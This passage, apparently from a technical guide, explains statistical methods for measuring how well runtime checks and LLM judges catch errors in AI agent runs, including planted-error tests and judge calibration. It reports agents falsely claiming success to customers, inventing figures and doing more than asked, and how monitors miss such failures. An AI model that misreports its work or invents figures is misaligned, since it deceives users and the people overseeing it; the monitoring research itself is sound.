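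Rechecking won't settle every case. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), pairs of annotators looking for the step that caused a long run to fail chose the same step only 40% of the time. Finding that step is harder than judging whether a given step is wrong, but a developer who labels whole runs has to do it.

### Sample sizes

The usual formula for the number of labels needed to estimate a share is

n = z² × p(1 − p) / m²

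where p is a rough guess at the share, m is the margin of error and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels. If the sample is a large part of a group of N steps, the developer needs only n / (1 + (n − 1) / N). The table applies both formulas to the check's precision, with a guess of 8.8% and 1,085 rejected steps.

| Margin on precision | Labels, basic formula | Labels, corrected for group size | Hours at 5 minutes |
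|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ±4 points | 193 | 164 | 14 |
| ±3 points | 343 | 261 | 22 |
| ±2 points | 771 | 451 | 38 |
| ±1 point | 3,083 | 803 | 67 |

A few hundred labels are enough for most purposes. The 164 labels in the first row are also enough to estimate the false-reject rate to within about 0.4 points, as long as misses are rare.

A margin of four points is useless for the share of accepted steps that are wrong, which is only 0.056%. Here the margin has to be a fraction r of the share itself, and the formula becomes

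n = z² × (1 − p) / (p × r²)

To get a margin of error of half the true value, the developer needs to label about 139 rejected steps but about 6,700 accepted ones, which is three-quarters of all the accepted steps in the log. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the same problem in safety testing, where 2,000 sampled model outputs typically contain no failures. Its solution is to alter the model so that it fails more often, then use those failures to estimate the original rate. The developer can't do this with a log of finished runs.

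### Dividing the labels between groups

Stratified sampling divides the log into groups, called strata, and samples each one separately. The split into rejected and accepted steps in the previous section is an example. For a fixed number of labels n, the most accurate estimate of the total number of errors comes from Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman:

n_h = n × N_h σ_h / Σ N σ

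N_h is the size of group h, and σ_h = √(p_h(1 − p_h)) measures how much its labels vary. If every step in a group has the same label, σ_h is zero and one label is enough. In the example, σ_h is 0.283 for rejected steps and 0.024 for accepted ones. Multiplying each by its group's size gives 307 and 211, so 59% of the labels should go to rejected steps, although these make up 11% of the log.

The next table compares ways to divide 500 labels. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimated number of errors and the true number, which is 100.

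| Division | Rejected steps | Accepted steps | Standard error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| In proportion to group size | 54 | 446 | 41.8 |
| As in the previous section | 200 | 300 | 23.0 |
| Equal | 250 | 250 | 21.5 |
| Neyman | 296 | 204 | 21.1 |

Proportional division is about half as accurate as the others, but an equal split is almost as good as the best one.

The best split also depends on which rate the developer wants to estimate. By the same reasoning, about 93% of the labels should go to rejected steps for the false-reject rate, and about 93% to accepted steps for sensitivity. Misses are so rare that even with the second split, the roughly 460 labels on accepted steps would include none about three times in four.

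Neyman allocation is hard to apply in practice because σ depends on the error rates that the labels are meant to measure. The developer can label a small first batch, estimate σ from it and divide the remaining labels accordingly. But if the first batch of accepted steps happens to contain no misses, the estimated σ is zero and the formula assigns no more labels to that group, so the developer would stop looking for misses there.

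Researchers who divide people between the two arms of an experiment face the same risk. *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (2022) shows that an allocation based on a small first batch can do arbitrarily worse than an equal split. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) finds that a mistake of a given size does the most harm when it leaves one group with hardly any of the sample. An equal split, or at least a guaranteed minimum for each group, is therefore a sensible start.

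Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, replace the unknown σ with an estimate that needs no labels. To test a large model, they have a smaller model answer each question ten times. They group the questions by how much the smaller model's answers vary and use its consistency to estimate σ for each group. They add a constant to every estimate so that no group gets too few labels. On four benchmarks, the method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling for the same accuracy. The benchmark questions had checkable answers, and the tests did not involve errors as rare as the misses in the example log.

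### Sampling suspicious steps more often

Importance sampling uses a score to choose individual steps to label. The score could be the check's own score for steps that fell below the threshold, or the verdict of a different check. The developer draws suspicious steps more often and corrects for this by giving each miss found a weight of 1 / (n × q), where n is the number of draws and q is the probability that any one draw picks that step.

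For example, suppose a score marks 915 of the 8,915 accepted steps as suspicious. The developer makes 1,000 draws, each with a 50% chance of coming from the suspicious group. A miss found in that group has a weight of 915 / 500, or 1.83, and one found among the other 8,000 steps has a weight of 8,000 / 500, or 16. Two misses in the suspicious group and none elsewhere would give an estimate of 3.7 misses in the log. A third miss, from the other group, would raise the estimate to 19.7.

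How much this helps depends on where the five real misses are.

| Sampling method and location of the misses | Misses found, on average | Standard error of estimated misses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Uniform random sampling | 0.6 | 6.7 |
| By score, all five suspicious | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| By score, four suspicious | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| By score, none suspicious | 0.3 | 8.9 |

When the score ranks errors badly, the estimate is still right on average, but it is less accurate than one from uniform sampling. Most samples contain no misses and give an estimate of zero, while a few contain a miss with a large weight and give an estimate far too high. The risk grows as the developer relies more heavily on the score to choose steps. If only 5% of draws came from the other 8,000 steps, a single miss there would count as 160 misses. If no draws came from those steps, the developer could never detect the misses there,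 and the estimate would be too low however many labels they bought.

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) used one language model to choose which of another model's answers to label and got more accurate estimates than random sampling on four text-classification tasks. Liu and colleagues adapted the method to longer generated answers but found that it did no better than random sampling. The model choosing what to label was often confident about questions that were difficult for the tested model. The method rarely sampled those questions, so the few it did sample had very large weights.

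### Combining strata and scores

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine the two methods. They divide the items into strata, give each stratum labels in proportion to its size, and use a score to choose items within it. They don't use Neyman allocation because its inputs are unknown. Their estimate of the error rate is

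Σ_j w_j × (1 / n_j) × Σ_k z_jk × p_j(x_jk) / q_j(x_jk)

Here w_j is stratum j's share of all items and n_j is its number of labels. The k-th item drawn from the stratum is x_jk, and z_jk is 1 if that item is wrong and 0 if it is correct. The item's weight, p_j / q_j, is its chance of selection under uniform sampling within the stratum divided by its actual chance of selection.

The combined method beats ordinary stratified sampling if the score reduces the variance within strata on average, weighted by stratum size. The score can increase the variance in some strata as long as it reduces the variance more in others.

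The comparison with plain importance sampling is less straightforward. Fixing the number of labels in each stratum removes one source of chance variation, but it also prevents the score from sending extra labels to a risky stratum. Let r_j be the share of draws that plain importance sampling would make in stratum j, e_j the stratum's error rate, and V_j the variance of the weighted results z × p_j / q_j within it. The combined method is at least as accurate if

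Σ_j w_j (w_j / r_j − 1) V_j + Var(w_j e_j / r_j) ≥ 0

where the variance in the second term is across strata drawn with probabilities r_j. The published theorem has r_j − w_j in the first term instead, because its proof gives an item the same weight under both methods. That is correct only if r_j equals w_j in every stratum.

The condition can fail in the example log if the suspicious steps and the others are the two strata and the score doesn't distinguish between steps within either one. Proportional allocation gives the suspicious stratum only 103 of the 1,000 labels. If that stratum contains four of the five misses, the standard error is 6.7, which is no better than with uniform sampling and worse than the 4.8 for plain importance sampling.

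Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested the methods on six datasets: tumour measurements (BCW), two sets of handwritten digits (Digits and MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR10), credit-card defaults and a proprietary industrial dataset. The models were ordinary classifiers, not agents, and had error rates from 0.44% to 18.88%. The last three columns show each method's efficiency relative to random sampling. A value of 9 means that the method's average squared error was a ninth of random sampling's, so random sampling would need about nine times as many labels to match it.

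| Dataset | Error rate | Labels | Stratified | Importance | Combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Proprietary | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Proprietary | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| MNIST | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| BCW | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Digits | 3.78% | 80 | not shown | 3.44 | 2.20 |
| CIFAR10 | 18.83% | 200 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.66 |
| CIFAR10 | 18.83% | 750 | 1.21 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
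| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

The biggest gain was on MNIST, where nearly all of it came from the score and stratifying alone did not help. On the tumour data, the score alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but combining it with strata produced a gain. Plain importance sampling did better than the combined method on Digits with 80 labels, though the paper's appendix gives its efficiency as 1.65 instead of 3.44. Its leads on CIFAR10 and the proprietary data, at the larger label counts, are too small to be conclusive. An adaptive version of importance sampling, which updates the score as labels arrive, reached 12.8 on MNIST with 1,400 labels, compared with 9.3 for the combined method.

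A ninefold gain would cut the 1,800 labels per miss to the equivalent of about 200. But it is unclear whether any score ranks an agent's accepted errors as well as a classifier's confidence ranks its mistakes. The check has already failed to detect these accepted errors, so its own score may be a poor guide to them. In the example, they are also nearly eight times rarer than errors in the proprietary dataset.

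### Planting errors

Developers can estimate sensitivity with fewer labels by creating errors on purpose and counting how many the check rejects. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) replaces one value in an agent's first tool call with a wrong value in the right format, such as Manchester for London or a date 180 days off. At the refund desk, a developer could change €108 to €120 in a copy of the run. If the check catches 95 of 100 planted errors, its sensitivity to errors of that kind is between 89% and 98%. Finding 100 natural errors by random labelling would take about 10,000 labels.

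A result from planted errors applies to natural ones only if the check catches both equally often. Mahmud compared the two kinds on the same 42 hardware designs. Across 12 models, the reviewers missed 28 of 504 natural bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones. The natural bugs came from language models that had tried to write correct code, so the surrounding code looked plausible, whereas each planted bug was a single changed operator or similar edit. The false-reject rate hardly differed, at 22% and 21%, because the correct designs were the same. If the check in the running example missed 5% of planted errors and missed natural ones three times as often, its sensitivity to natural errors would be 85%. The 95 errors it caught would then imply about 17 misses instead of 5.

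*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger gap in small models trained to notice planted mistakes in multiplication and Sudoku. One model recognised 83% of planted multiplication errors but only 20% of natural ones, although the planting program could reproduce 99% of the natural errors exactly. On Sudoku, another model recognised 94% of planted errors and 8% of natural ones. Because these models had trained on planted errors, the gap may be smaller for a check that hasn't. Still, the result shows that a model can recognise planted errors far more often than natural ones even when the two have the same form.

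Dubey's study compares planted and natural failures in agents. Across several sets of runs with planted faults, the main statistical monitor caught 48% to 100% of loops, and on four of five sets it caught 66% to 86% of sudden goal changes. It did worse when the fault was in the content, catching at most 20% of wrong documents. Dubey also collected 30 runs with no planted faults, and 11 of them failed. In seven the agent stopped without finishing, and in one it gave an answer that its sources did not support. The other three were the runs with invented figures mentioned earlier, and the monitors caught one of them. The monitors ranked the 11 failures no better than chance. A simple rule caught all seven unfinished runs by testing whether the last step was empty or a bare tool call.

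The natural and planted failures are not directly comparable, because they were mostly of different kinds and the agents with natural failures ran at a higher randomness setting than the one used to calibrate the monitors. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a natural loop is harder to catch than a planted one, but it does show that planted errors can leave out the failures that actually occur. For instance, Dubey could not plant an invented figure in a live run, because the agent has to invent it. Provoking agents into inventing figures worked better and produced 26 cases, all of which the rules caught.

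Planted errors can also be harder to catch than natural ones. McAleese and colleagues paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into model-written code and asked them to confirm that a model reviewer sometimes missed each one. People found these bugs harder to spot than natural ones, but the natural bugs in the comparison had already been caught by a person. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) summarises earlier software-testing research, which found that faults planted by hand can make tests look worse than they are, while carefully chosen automatic changes give a good indication of how well tests work. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026), however, cites a finding that scores on automatic changes correlate only weakly with the detection of real faults when the number of tests is held constant.

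Sensitivity also depends on where in a run an error occurs. In *MAADBench* (2026), which tests detectors on teams of agents, some detectors caught the first error in a chain less often than the same errors in isolation, by up to 4 percentage points. They usually caught errors in the middle of a chain more often, by up to 12 points. A sensitivity estimate based on single planted errors could therefore be too high or too low.

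Planted errors are most useful for finding a check's weaknesses. If the check accepts a €120 refund when the tool authorised €108, the developer has found a gap without labelling anything. A high score on planted errors is weaker evidence that the check works, and the developer should report it separately for each kind of error rather than as the check's overall sensitivity.

### When another label is worth buying

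A developer should buy another label only if it could change the threshold or the decision to enforce the check. Sometimes no labels are necessary. Suppose the developer will let the check block steps only if its false-reject rate is below 2%, and knows that at most 5% of the 10,000 steps are wrong. Then at most 500 of the 1,085 rejections can be correct, so the false-reject rate is at least 585 / 9,500, or 6.2%. The developer can therefore decide not to enforce the check without labeling any steps.

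In other cases, a small sample is enough. Suppose reviewing rejections is worthwhile if at least 5% of them are real errors, a figure that depends on costs discussed later. If 9 of the first 100 labelled rejections are real errors, the 95% interval for precision is 4.8% to 16.2%, which includes 5% and leaves the decision open. If 18 of the first 200 are real errors, the interval is 5.8% to 13.8%, and the developer can stop labelling. The developer should decide in advance when to check the results, because stopping the first time the interval excludes 5% raises the chance of a wrong decision above the 5% implied by a 95% interval.

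Labeling accepted steps is often not worth the work. The choice between this check and no check depends on the errors it catches and the false alarms it raises, since the errors it misses would go through either way. Sensitivity matters if the developer plans to rely on the check instead of another safeguard. If the check has caught 95 errors, the developer would need to label about 1,100 accepted steps and find no misses to show that sensitivity is at least 80%. That would take more than 90 hours, and in the example there is about an even chance that the sample would contain a miss and leave the question open.

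A developer considering a lower threshold only needs to label steps whose verdict would change. For example, the lower threshold might reject another 400 steps. If the developer labels a random 100 of them and finds no errors, then at most about 12 of the 400 are likely to be wrong, and the lower threshold would add at least about 388 false alarms. If catching 12 more errors wouldn't justify that many false alarms, the developer can keep the current threshold and stop labelling.

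## Using a model judge as a cheap labeler

People would need about 830 hours to label all 10,000 steps of the example log. A model judge could do it for the price of 10,000 model calls, but it would get some labels wrong. When errors are rare, most of the steps it flags may be correct. A developer can adjust the count of flagged steps for the judge's expected mistakes. This works well when errors are common, but when they are rare, the developer has to know the judge's false-reject rate to within a fraction of a percentage point.

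### Correcting the raw count

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false-reject rate of 2% reads the log and flags 300 steps, or 3%. That count includes some correct steps and leaves out the wrong steps the judge missed. These two errors cancel only if about 9% of steps are wrong. The raw count is too high if fewer steps are wrong and too low if more are.

As with the check's alarm rate, the share of steps flagged is a = πs + (1 − π)f, where s and f are now the judge's sensitivity and false-reject rate. Solving for the base rate gives

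π = (a − f) / (s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the example it gives 0.01 / 0.78, or 1.3%, so the log contains about 128 wrong steps. The judge flagged 103 of them, and its other 197 flags are false.

The numerator is the difference between two similar numbers, so a small error in f changes the answer a lot. The table keeps the flagged share at 3% and the sensitivity at 0.80.

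| Judge's false-reject rate | Implied error rate |
|---:|---:|
| 1.5% | 1.9% |
| 2.0% | 1.3% |
| 2.5% | 0.6% |
| 3.0% | 0% |
| 3.5% | below zero |

Raising f from 2% to 2.5% halves the estimated error rate. If 30% of steps were wrong, the same mistake would lower the estimate only from 30% to 29.5%. Sensitivity matters much less than f in the first case, where a sensitivity of 0.70 or 0.90 gives an estimated error rate of 1.5% or 1.1%.

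### What measured judges are like

Developers sometimes assume a judge's error rates instead of measuring them. Dubey simulated a system in which a lightweight monitor passes doubtful cases to a judge, and assumed that the judge had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-reject rate of 0.02. On 161 labelled prompts, the Gemini 2.5 Flash judge described earlier had a sensitivity of 0.548 and a false-reject rate of 0.052. With these measured rates, the system recovered 43% of the detections that judging every step would have produced, compared with 82% with the assumed rates.

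Using the assumed rates to correct a count of flagged items would have been just as misleading. If 1% of items were wrong, a judge with the measured rates would flag 5.7% of all items, and correcting that figure with the assumed rates would give an error rate of 4.2%. Correcting with the measured rates wouldn't help much either, because the 95% interval for the false-reject rate runs from 2% to 13%. The corrected error rate could be anything from zero to about 7%.

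*TeamBench* (2026), a test of agents that work in teams, found similar rates in 1,083 runs where one agent verified the others' work. The verifiers accepted 49% of incomplete work and rejected 6.6% of valid work. False-reject rates ranged from 0% to 19% across verifier models from three providers, so a developer can't safely rely on a rate measured on another model.

A small test with no false alarms is also not enough to estimate the share of faulty runs precisely. Mohammadi's 14-billion-parameter judge rejected none of 100 clean runs, but if it flagged 3% of a deployed agent's runs, the true share of faulty runs could be anywhere from zero to about 3.5%.

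### An interval for the corrected rate

The corrected rate needs an interval that allows for uncertainty in the judge's own error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give one for a judge that people have tested on a set of human-labelled items, called the calibration set. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[a(1 − a)/N + (1 − π)² f(1 − f)/n_c + π² s(1 − s)/n_w] / (s − f)²

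where N is the number of items the judge has labelled, and n_c and n_w are the numbers of correct and wrong items in the calibration set. More judge verdicts shrink only the first term. When errors are rare, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the second term, the judge's false-reject rate.

Suppose the developer has human labels for 100 correct and 100 wrong steps, and the judge flagged 2 of the correct ones and 80 of the wrong ones. The formula gives 1.3% plus or minus 3.5 points. Lee and colleagues recommend adding a few imaginary results to each count to avoid overstating the certainty of estimates from small samples. This gives an interval from 0% to 4.2%. In their simulations with 200 calibration labels, intervals calculated this way contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw count almost never did.

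Dividing the labels differently narrows the interval. When the judge is fairly accurate, the best ratio is roughly

n_w / n_c = a / (1 − a) × √((1 − s) / f)

In the example, that means labelling about 182 correct steps and 18 wrong ones, which cuts the margin from 3.5 points to 2.6. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling ten of each kind to estimate the judge's error rates, then using this rule to split the remaining labels.

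Wrong steps are hard to find by random sampling. At an error rate of 1.3%, a developer would have to label about 1,400 random steps to find 18 wrong ones, and those labels would be enough to estimate the error rate without a judge. Finding a wrong step among the check's rejections takes only about 11 labels. The judge may recognise those errors more easily than the ones the check missed, but a moderate mistake in estimating the judge's sensitivity has little effect on an estimate for the whole log.

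### When direct labelling needs fewer labels

The same human labels could go to a random sample of steps, with the developer simply counting the errors. Lee and colleagues worked out when calibrating a judge gives a more accurate estimate than that, assuming unlimited free judge verdicts. For a judge that is equally accurate on correct and wrong items, their condition gives these minimum accuracies:

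| Base rate | Judge must be right on more than |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 85.4% |
| 10% | 92.9% |
| 1% | 99.0% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% |

When errors are rare, the judge's own error rate has to be about as low as the agent's. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two answers is better, and none met this condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier comparison task.

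Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, express the comparison as a ratio. It divides the number of human labels needed for direct random sampling by the number needed to calibrate the judge, at the same accuracy:

π(1 − π)(s − f)² / [(1 − π)√(f(1 − f)) + π√(s(1 − s))]²

A ratio above 1 means the judge saves labels. In the example the ratio is 0.37. To estimate the error rate to within half its value, the developer would need about 1,200 labels for direct sampling or 3,200 to calibrate the judge. At a base rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 0.80, the judge would save labels only if its false-reject rate were below about 0.6%.

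Choi and colleagues tested how often real judges save labels by having eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, which makes 56 pairs. On MMLU-Pro, which has text questions, only six pairs had a ratio above 1, and the highest was 1.45, for GPT-5.5 judging Llama 3.1 8B. No pair had a ratio above 1 on MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images. Even highly accurate judges did not always save labels. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but the ratio was 0.25, so calibrating it would take four times as many labels as sampling directly.

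Judge calls also cost money. For the six favourable pairs, the judge becomes cheaper overall once a human label costs more than $0.09, $0.34, $0.75, $0.80, $4.33 or $21.55, depending on the pair. A five-minute label at $30 an hour costs $2.50, so four of the six would be worth using. These figures leave out the cost of finding enough wrong answers for calibration. The models also got many questions wrong (GPT-5.5 missed about 19%), and a judge is far more useful at that error rate than when checking an agent with an error rate of 1%.

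### Prediction-powered inference

Rogan–Gladen uses the human labels only to measure the judge. But if the labelled steps are a random sample of the log, they are also direct evidence of the agent's error rate. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name, makes use of both:

estimated error rate = share flagged in the unlabelled steps − average of (judge's verdict − human label) in the labelled steps

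Suppose the developer has reviewers label 1,000 random steps from a log of 10,000. The judge flags 30 of them and the reviewers find 13 wrong, so the judge overstates the error rate by 1.7 percentage points. The judge also flags 3% of the other 9,000 steps, and subtracting 1.7 points gives an estimated error rate of 1.3%. The developer doesn't need to estimate the judge's sensitivity or false-reject rate separately.

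In this example, however, the developer would do better to ignore the judge. The judge disagrees with the reviewers on 2.2% of steps, while only 1.3% of steps are wrong, so the adjustment adds more noise than the verdicts remove. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adding a weight λ, which sets how much the judge counts:

estimated error rate = share wrong in the labelled steps + λ × (share flagged in the unlabelled steps − share flagged in the labelled steps)

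Setting λ to 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The best value here is about 0.31. The standard errors below come from applying the formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) to the example's 1,000 random labels and 9,000 further judge verdicts.

| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
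|---|---:|
| Human labels alone | 0.36 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.64 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.50 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 0.31 |

Chen and colleagues prove that the original prediction-powered method always has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. They also prove that, for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best λ is as accurate as any method can be without further assumptions. So the poor results for judges in the previous comparison are partly due to the estimator. The gain is still modest, since the 9,000 judge verdicts help only as much as about 310 extra human labels, or 26 hours of work.

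The developer also has to estimate λ from the data, and Choi and colleagues cite studies in which this added considerable uncertainty when labels were few. Thirteen errors in 1,000 labels provide little data for the estimate. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) tried another way to deal with scarce labels. They estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together but restrict the judge's rates to a range that the labelled data make plausible. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with the methods they tested that treat all items alike. A version that also grouped items by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The restriction can bias the estimate if the judge's true rates lie outside the range.

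### Reusing a calibration for another agent

Rogan–Gladen has one practical advantage over prediction-powered inference. Lee and colleagues show that if the judge's error rates stay the same, the developer can reuse them after the agent's error rate changes. The prediction-powered adjustment depends on the agent's error rate, so it needs new labels when that rate changes. Reusing the judge's error rates would reduce labeling for a developer who updates an agent every few weeks, but those rates can depend on which agent is being judged, so an update may change them.

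In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used Mistral Large to judge how two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. The judge's s − f, which measures how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. The next table gives the estimated difference in accuracy, where negative numbers mean that Gemma seemed worse.

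| Method | Gemma minus Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Raw judge verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one calibration for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibrations | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibrations | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Sharing a calibration made the raw result worse and produced a confident estimate in the wrong direction. The formula divides by s − f, so the error from any mismatch between the calibration and the model grows as the judge gets weaker. PPI++ gave the right direction but tripled the difference, and its interval excluded the true value.

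Fiedler recommends measuring s − f separately for each model and distrusting a shared calibration when the values differ. A shared calibration can also mislead when the values are similar. On mathematics questions, s − f showed no clear difference between the models, and their true accuracies were 0.3 points apart. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

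This diagnostic can fail entirely when errors are rare. Suppose the judge flags 2.5% of a new agent's steps, compared with 3% for the old one. Using the old false-reject rate of 2%, the new agent's estimated error rate is 0.6%, half the old rate. But if the new agent writes more clearly and the judge's false-reject rate on its steps is 1.5%, its actual error rate is still 1.3%. The change in s − f, from 0.78 to 0.785, is too small to notice. The developer needs to compare the false-reject rates directly, and doing so this precisely takes thousands of labels on correct steps.

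### Mistakes in the human labels

All these corrections rely on the human labels being correct. Suppose reviewers label the whole example log and find all 100 wrong steps, but also mark 1% of the 9,900 correct steps as errors. They record 199 errors, 99 of them false, so the base rate appears to be about 2% instead of 1%.

This makes the check look much worse. It rejects 95 of the real errors and, if the reviewers' mistakes are independent of its verdicts, about 10 of the 99 spurious ones. Its measured sensitivity is therefore 105 / 199, or 0.53, instead of 0.95. The measured false-reject rate stays at 10%, because removing 99 steps from 9,900 barely affects it.

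Calibrating a judge against these labels doesn't correct the reviewers' mistakes. The judge with a true sensitivity of 0.80 would appear to have a sensitivity of 0.41, and the Rogan–Gladen correction would return an error rate of 2%, the same rate the reviewers recorded.

The remedy that takes the least work is to extend the second review, suggested earlier for apparent misses, to every step that the first reviewer marked as wrong. In the example this adds 199 labels, or about 17 hours. The second reviewer shouldn't know how the first one decided. If the second reviewer also errs on 1% of correct steps, independently of the first, only about one correct step is still recorded as an error, and the measured sensitivity returns to 0.94. This review can't recover real errors that the first reviewer overlooked, but those distort the figures less than spurious errors do. If reviewers miss 5% of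 real errors at random, the recorded number falls by five and the check's measured sensitivity barely changes.

The second review works less well if both reviewers misunderstand the task in the same way. If the second repeats half of the first one's mistakes, about 50 spurious errors remain and the measured sensitivity is 0.67. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a study of agents that do more than the user asked, gives an example of a reviewer misunderstanding the task. A person who had not seen one model judge's verdicts agreed with it on seven of ten runs. According to the study, they disagreed on the rest because the person misread the written criteria, and adding an unstated requirement that the behaviour be serious enough to matter would change what the labels measure. When reviewers disagree, a developer should have someone compare the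 step with the written definition of an error before deciding who is wrong.

### When the judge shares the check's blind spots

A judge is least reliable as a labeler when it tends to make the same mistakes as the check. Suppose the developer uses the judge from the earlier example to label the check's 1,085 rejections. The judge flags 76 of the 95 real errors. If its mistakes are unrelated to the check's, it also flags about 20 of the 990 correct steps, so the check's precision appears to be 8.8%, which matches the true value by coincidence.

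Now suppose that odd-looking steps mislead both the check and the judge, and that 150 of the judge's 198 false flags fall on steps the check wrongly rejected. The judge then confirms 226 of the 1,085 rejections, so precision appears to be 21%. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with the judge's overall false-reject rate of 2% raises the figure to 24%. As with a second check that confirms alarms, the relevant rate is the one on correct steps the check has already rejected, here 150 / 990, or 15%. Using that rate in the correction gives 8.8% again. The developer therefore has to calibrate the judge separately on rejected and accepted steps.

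Shared blind spots also hide misses. If the judge accepts the same five wrong steps that the check accepted, a developer who trusts it will conclude that the check catches everything. Even a judge with different blind spots can't count the misses reliably. It would flag about 182 of the 8,915 accepted steps, four of them real misses. Correcting that count for a false-reject rate of 1.9% would give an estimate of 16 misses, while correcting for 2.1% would give a negative number. When errors are rare, a judge is more useful for choosing which steps people should label than for replacing their labels. People could read the 182 flagged steps in about 15 hours and find four of the five misses, whereas random labelling takes about 1,800 labels to find each one.

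A developer can measure how much the blind spots overlap. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted errors in the runs of medical agents. A rule-based checker caught 71% of the errors, a majority vote of model judges caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. If their misses had been unrelated, the total would have been 96%, so the rules and the judges had no noticeable blind spot in common on these planted errors. By contrast, the benchmark's own grader caught 91% of the errors overall but passed all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check.

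A judge that misses different errors from the check still helps only with errors it can detect. Advani's strongest judge found only 13% of false successes when allowed to flag 10% of runs, barely more than the 10% that random flagging would find on average. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that using a different model as the judge isn't enough either, because two models can give the same wrong answer when both rely on the same outdated source. At the refund desk, a check and a judge both using an old copy of the policy that omits the restocking fee would accept a €120 refund, but a judge that looked up the current policy would flag it.

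## Base rates that differ by task and change over time

The example log has a single base rate of 1%, but a working agent usually handles several kinds of task and makes far more errors on some than on others. The mix of tasks changes from month to month, as do the agent's model, prompt and tools. Precision measured on last month's log may therefore be wrong for a particular kind of task or for this month. A developer can correct for a new base rate without new labels only if the check's sensitivity and false-reject rate have stayed the same, and they often change too.

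### False success in three kinds of customer service

Advani's study of false success gives error rates for three kinds of task. Its main collection contains 9,876 runs from the public τ²-Bench leaderboard, in which agents from eight model families serve simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. A program marks a run as failed if the final database differs from the one the task required.

The program found 1,730 failed runs, but it doesn't check what the agent told the customer. Advani therefore searched each failed run's closing message for set phrases. He labelled the run a false success if the message claimed that something "has been processed", and an honest failure if it used wording such as "I cannot" or offered to transfer the customer to a person. Runs whose messages had both kinds of wording, or neither, counted as ambiguous. The search produced 616 false successes, 753 honest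 failures and 361 ambiguous runs. A person reviewed 200 runs, half labelled false successes and half honest failures, and agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

Advani reports false successes mainly as a share of failures. That share is only 3% in telecom, far below the airline and retail figures given earlier. A runtime check also inspects successful runs, so its base rate is false successes as a share of all runs. The table shows that rate and the results of a hypothetical check with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false-reject rate of 5%. The airline and retail counts come from rounded percentages and could be off by about two.

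| Domain | Runs | False successes | Base rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Airline | 1,797 | 177 | 9.8% | 142 | 81 | 64% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 424 | 10.5% | 339 | 180 | 65% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 15 | 0.4% | 12 | 202 | 6% |
| All | 9,876 | 616 | 6.2% | 493 | 463 | 52% |

Roughly two in three of the same check's alarms are correct in the airline and retail domains, compared with about one in 18 in telecom. Advani suggests that false success may be rare in telecom because the simulated customer can also inspect and change the system, which makes a false claim easier to expose. Only one domain in the study gives the customer this access, so the study can't rule out other explanations.

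The telecom figure is also the least certain. About 80 telecom failures were ambiguous, and if all were false successes, the base rate would be 2.3% and the precision 28%. Under the same assumption, airline precision would rise only from 64% to 72%.

The share of failures that were false successes also varied with the agent's model. It was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Advani also examined coding agents in AppWorld, the simulated collection of everyday apps. Two of the agent designs record their own assessment of whether they succeeded in a database, so the labels don't depend on wording. Using models that are now old, these agents falsely recorded success in 1,425 of 3,510 runs (41%).

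### What a pooled figure hides

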